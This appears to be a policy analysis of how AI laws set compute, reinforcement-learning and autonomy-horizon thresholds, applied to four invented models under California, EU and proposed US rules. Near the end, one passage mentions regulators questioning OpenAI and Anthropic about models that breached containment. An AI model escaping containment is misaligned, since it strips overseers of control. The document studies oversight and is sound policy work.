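Dividing the largest training run's compute by 10 gives a threshold that covers every model within one order of magnitude of that run. The median forecast under this rule is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, and the 90% ranges for those years fall between 6 and 35. The median forecasts for a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP imply about 32 new models in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. A regulator with a fixed staff could plan much more easily under the moving threshold.

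Developers might find the rule harder to predict, because the limit depends on a competitor's training run, which may be secret. Kumar and Manning's example mostly solves this problem by fixing the comparison at the start of each three-month period. A regulator that knew the size of the largest run could publish the resulting limit without naming the model. A developer whose training lasted longer than three months would also need to know which period's limit applied. The simplest choice would be the period in which training began.

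The more serious drawback is that the law can stop covering models that are no safer than before. If the largest run grows from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the limit rises from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26. A new model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would then no longer be covered, although it could do just as much harm. Kumar and Manning point out that the choice of limit depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the frontier. A relative limit may be reasonable for hacking, where defenders can use stronger models to find and fix flaws first. It seems much less suitable for help with biological weapons, because a better model elsewhere doesn't make a pathogen less dangerous.

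A moving compute limit would also miss more of the efficient models trained with reinforcement learning, since one company's very large pre-training run would raise the limit for everyone else. A regulator could instead compare measured abilities. EU law already does something similar, because its standard of high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models. An autonomy trigger set at, say, half the longest horizon of any released model would work similarly. But it would combine the measurement errors of two models, and a rival's test result could add or remove a developer's duties.

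### Small firms and rules that miss

The forty-person company that trains a hacking agent for $3 million can tell from its budget that California's law doesn't cover it. If a law set an absolute post-training limit of 10^24 FLOP, the company could tell just as easily that it was covered. A rule can therefore cover more small firms without leaving them uncertain about their status. Firms would be uncertain only if they were close to a limit or if their status depended on facts about someone else's model.

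An autonomy trigger would leave many more firms unsure whether the rule covers them. Every company that trains an open model further would have to pay for a test or guess, even if it was only teaching the model a new language. A legislature could require testing only above a minimum amount of post-training compute, so that most small firms could tell from their own records that they were exempt. That would bring back some of the accounting problems, but only for companies near the minimum.

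The uncertainty matters less when the first duty is small. A firm that unexpectedly has to notify a regulator and run some tests loses a few weeks. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a firm that learned late that it needed approval could have a finished model it wasn't allowed to sell. A small developer might run out of money during that delay, though a large one can absorb it.

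A stable rule can also do harm if it misses dangerous models, but the harm falls on people other than developers. Legislators can protect developers from rule changes with notice periods, defaults for missing information and limits that apply only to training begun after a set date, but they can't give similar protection to a hospital whose network an unregulated agent breaks into. This is a reason to accept some uncertainty in rules about notification and testing, while keeping a more predictable trigger for licensing or a halt. It is also a reason to let the regulator lower a threshold as well as raise it, with the same 180 days' notice either way.

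## The rules applied to four example models

Every rule so far makes some mistakes in order to avoid others, and fixed examples make them easier to compare. Suppose four developers finish the models below in the same month. (The letters start afresh here and don't refer to the models A, B and C in the earlier comparison of weights.)

| Model | Pre-training (FLOP) | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Unweighted total (FLOP) | True 50% horizon |
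|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 20 hours |
| B | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 60 hours |
| C | 5 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 30 hours |
| D | 3 × 10^24, by distillation from B | none | 3 × 10^24 | 45 hours |

Model A is an old-fashioned large model, with 4% of its compute in reinforcement learning. B's developer split the model's compute equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning, as xAI seems to have done for Grok 4. C is a small model that has had nearly as much reinforcement learning as pre-training. B wrote training data for D, and D's total includes the compute used to write that data, which the EU would count, but not the compute used to train B.

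These numbers are invented, and D's are the most speculative because no published test shows a distilled model keeping three quarters of its teacher's horizon while using under 4% of its teacher's compute. The examples are also deliberately difficult cases, so they show how the rules disagree but not how often they would in practice.

### Coverage under each rule

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
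| Unweighted total above 10^26 | covered | no | no | no |
| Weighted total above 10^26, with w = 5 | covered (1.45 × 10^26) | covered (2.4 × 10^26) | no (2.5 × 10^25) | no (3 × 10^24) |
| Unweighted total above 10^26, or reinforcement learning above 3 × 10^24 | covered | covered | covered | no |
| Horizon above 40 hours | no | covered | no | covered |
| Unweighted total above 10^25, as in the EU | covered | covered | no | no |

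California's limit of 10^26 covers only the model with the shortest horizon. Weighting reinforcement-learning compute by 5 adds B, the most autonomous of the four, and a separate limit on reinforcement-learning compute also adds C. Only the horizon trigger covers D, because the other rules depend on compute and D's developer used too little to reach their limits.

A has had three times as much pre-training as B, so a regulator worried about biological weapons would want A examined first and would not consider it a false alarm. A regulator worried about agents that break into networks would start with B and D.

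For the models in the table, the EU's lower limit gives the same result as the weight of 5, but the two differ for other models. Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2026 imply that lowering the limit would add about 53 models, including many trained with little reinforcement learning. A weight would add only models trained with a lot of it.

### Changing the weight and the labels

A model comes under the weighted rule when

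w > (L − P) / R

where L is the limit, P is pre-training compute and R is reinforcement-learning compute. For B the right side is (10^26 − 4 × 10^25) / (4 × 10^25), or 1.5. For C it is 23.75. A is over the limit on pre-training alone, and no weight can bring in D.

Any weight above 1.5 and up to 23.75 therefore gives the same result for these four models. A legislature choosing between 5 and 10 would see no difference, but the choice between 10 and 40 matters because a weight of 40 would bring C under the rule. Both 10 and 40 are defensible readings of the evidence on o1. The limit matters just as much as the weight, since at the EU's limit of 10^25, C comes under the rule once w passes 1.25.

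Relabelling is harder for B's developer than one might expect. Each operation that moves from the reinforcement-learning category to the ordinary one lowers the weighted total by w − 1, or 4. To get from 2.4 × 10^26 down to the limit, the developer has to move

(2.4 × 10^26 − 10^26) / 4 = 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

which is 87.5% of its reinforcement learning. In the run worked through earlier, with automatic tests for scoring, generating rollouts took 57% of the operations. If the same share holds for B, calling all the rollouts synthetic data brings the total down only to about 1.5 × 10^26. The developer would also have to reclassify most of the updates, perhaps by training on the best attempts with supervised fine-tuning, and that would change the method as well as its name.

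A higher weight makes it even harder for B's developer to stay below the limit by relabeling. The developer would have to relabel half of B's reinforcement learning at a weight of 2 and 94% at a weight of 10. B's unweighted total is 2 × 10^25 operations below the limit, and each operation still labeled as reinforcement learning adds w − 1 to that total, where w is the weight.

The separate limit is just as hard to avoid for B's developer but easy to avoid for C's. C exceeds it by 10^24 FLOP, so its developer needs to relabel only a quarter of its reinforcement learning. Classifying the rollouts as data would leave 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The developer could also stop training a little sooner.

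### A twofold error in the horizon

The last column below assumes that 95% of test results fall within a factor of two of the true value, and that errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

| Model | Result if half the true value | Result if double the true value | Chance of a result above 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 hours | 40 hours | about 2.5% |
| B | 30 hours | 120 hours | 87% |
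| C | 15 hours | 60 hours | 21% |
| D | 22.5 hours | 90 hours | 63% |

A twofold underestimate would make the trigger miss both B and D, while a twofold overestimate would wrongly include C and put A exactly at the threshold. If the errors for the four models are independent, the trigger has about a 43% chance of classifying all of them correctly. Assuming only a twofold error is also optimistic, because the top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than four times its central estimate.

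If heavy duties applied only when the whole range was above 40 hours, a twofold error would exempt all four models. B would be covered only if the error were smaller than a factor of 1.5, and D only if it were smaller than a factor of 1.125. No published horizon for a leading model comes near that precision. If the developer instead had to show that the whole range was at or below 40 hours, B, C and D would all be covered. With tests this imprecise, who bears the burden of proof matters more than whether the limit is 35 or 45 hours.

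### A filter followed by a test

These errors are easier to tolerate if the compute count determines only who must notify a regulator and run tests, and the test results determine who must do more. Heim and Koessler's filter works this way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes thresholds the same way, but it cites Heim and Koessler for the idea, so it isn't independent support.

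*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, also concludes that training compute may work best as a low-cost first screen and should not be used alone. It describes four kinds of threshold, based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's test results or the model's effect on the public, and recommends choosing the kind that fits the law's purpose. It adds that a duty can't sensibly begin before anyone can measure what triggers it. Rules about training data, for example, are of little use if the developer learns only after release that they applied. In a two-stage law, any duty that applies during training must therefore depend on compute or spending.

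*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. Participants generally agreed that different thresholds could serve different purposes. One might call for closer scrutiny and another for extra safeguards or a pause, using measures that could include compute, capabilities and autonomy. They widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable, but they were divided on what role it should play and unsure how many tiers there should be. The survey dates from the very start of reasoning models and did not include a direct question about whether thresholds were a good tool.

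The next table compares several possible filters for deciding which models take a 40-hour test. It assumes that the test results are accurate, that companies spending over $1 billion a year on AI research made models A and B, and that small companies made C and D.

| Filter | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^26 | test only | outside | outside | outside |
| Total above 10^25 | test only | heavier duties | outside | outside |
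| Total above 10^25, or reinforcement learning above 3 × 10^24 | test only | heavier duties | test only | outside |
| Total above 2 × 10^24 | test only | heavier duties | test only | heavier duties |
| Developer spends over $1 billion | test only | heavier duties | outside | outside |

The top row shows why American legislators should be careful about adding an autonomy test to a compute threshold of 10^26. Model A would no longer have the heavier duties and model B would never be tested, so none of the four models would have those duties. The autonomy test applies only to models above the compute threshold, so the threshold has to be low.

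Current American proposals don't combine a low filter with a test. A bill from autumn 2025, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require a federal evaluation of every model above 10^26 operations and make its developer hand over code, training data and weights on request. Of the four models, only A would be evaluated. The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend on a developer's size, not on what its models can do. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the Act, notes that reporting duties start on the day a developer crosses the compute limit, and estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. B's developer would be in none of the tiers if it had never trained a model above 10^26 operations. The Act's emergency orders also apply only to frontier developers, though according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its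 implementing office* they could suspend or restrict even a company's internal models.

D is the hardest model for the rules to cover. If B's developer had made D itself, the spending filter would cover it without a count of operations. If an outside company made D by buying B's answers and training on them, the regulator would need either a very low general limit or a special one for distilled models. The tenfold lower threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest for distilled models would cover D if the general limit were 10^25, but not if it were 10^26. At 10^25, it would also spare the regulator from testing every ordinary model of D's size.

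### The EU's presumption

EU law already has most of the parts of a two-stage system, but in a different order. The full set of duties applies first, and the provider can then argue that it should be exempt.

A's provider would find it difficult to use the exit. Article 52 of the AI Act allows a rebuttal only "exceptionally", and the European Commission will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A's is more than twelve times the threshold. A's 20-hour horizon would help the provider's case, since B's is three times as long. But the legal question is whether A matches the most advanced models in general, and A could match them in science while lagging as an agent. Even if the Commission accepted the rebuttal, the provider would have to notify it again if the facts behind that decision changed substantially, as they might after another round of reinforcement learning.

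B is also over the threshold, and its long horizon makes its classification hard to dispute. C and D are below it, so the Commission would have to designate them individually. Recital 111 presents designation as a complement to the compute threshold, for models with equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria in Annex XIII include test results, the model's "level of autonomy" and the tools it can use. They also include its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A 45-hour horizon would be good evidence for designating D, though no single criterion is decisive.

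Article 51 covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute, so in principle D doesn't need to be designated. But under the Commission's guidelines, until the Commission adds other benchmarks by delegated act, a provider must notify it only if a model crosses the compute threshold or if the provider makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. D's developer has done neither if it trained a new model on B's answers.

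If B's own provider made D, D could also share B's classification under the Commission's broad reading of a model's lifecycle. But the exclusion of a parent model's compute in distillation weighs against this, and the guidelines don't specify which of the two should prevail.

The Commission first has to find out what C and D can do. Both are large enough to count as general-purpose models, so their providers must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. A regulator could use this documentation to choose candidates for designation. But providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model has already been classified as a systemic risk. If C's developer published its weights under a free and open-source licence, the Commission would have to test the model itself or wait for an alert.

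Article 90 of the AI Act allows a scientific panel of independent experts to alert the AI Office to particular models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel's members took up their posts in June 2026 and were still scoping their initial work on evaluations and loss of control in late November. By then they had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment. Finding a small firm's distilled agent is a different task, because OpenAI and Anthropic are already among the most closely watched companies in the world.

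### The price of the second stage

A low filter would require a lot of testing. At METR's figure of one to two weeks per evaluation, the roughly 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP expected in 2028 would take 48 to 96 weeks of work, enough to occupy one to two teams all year. Nobody has published a comparable forecast for a filter of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If it covered 150 new models a year, testing them would take three to six teams, not counting repeat tests after further training.

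Much of this testing could take little effort. An evaluator who finds that a model fails nearly every two-hour task doesn't need to try it on 40-hour ones. Kumar and Manning offer two broader responses to a growing number of covered models: lighten the duties for less risky models while expanding the regulator's capacity, or exclude some models altogether. Excluding models would need care, because C and D look like the kind of small model a regulator would exclude.

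Developers would bear costs as well. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 chip prices, D's own training cost about $2 million and A's about $88 million. A two-week delay and an outside evaluation would be a trivial expense for A's developer but a real one for D's. That is a reason for the regulator to pay for small developers' first test, or to let them release the model during the test if the early results are clearly low. The alternative to a low general filter, which sets special limits for reinforcement learning and distillation, would require fewer tests, but developers would have to keep three counts and could dispute two more labels.

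The second stage also needs a common standard. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels that companies set for themselves. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's level depends on the additional harm expected, so a model can meet the first without meeting the second. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold. If the law relied on companies' own levels, B's duties would depend on which company built it. The California report also warns, based on an earlier New York AI rule, that when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, most may conclude that it doesn't.

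Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum that outsiders can audit and companies can exceed. For cyberattacks, they would multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, and multiply the result by a factor s for how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights. Suppose B and D were equally good at hacking, but B's developer vetted its customers (s = 0.5) and D's published the weights (s = 2). D would then add four times as much expected harm, although both would score the same on a horizon test. These two values of s are made up, and the paper's own figures for cyber risk are also illustrative. For biological risk, they found too little evidence to set a number.

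A two-stage law could stall at this point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) applies its objection about loss of control to cyber and biological capabilities too, and adds that OpenAI's blueprint would leave a government testing centre to develop evaluation methods later with the companies it measures. It compares this with a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. A legislature that postponed every serious duty until the tests were ready might wait as long. It could instead apply Heim and Koessler's early but removable security requirement to every model above 10^25 FLOP. A's developer would then pay for some protection it might not need, but B's weights would be secure during the months of reinforcement learning, before anyone could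 measure B's horizon.
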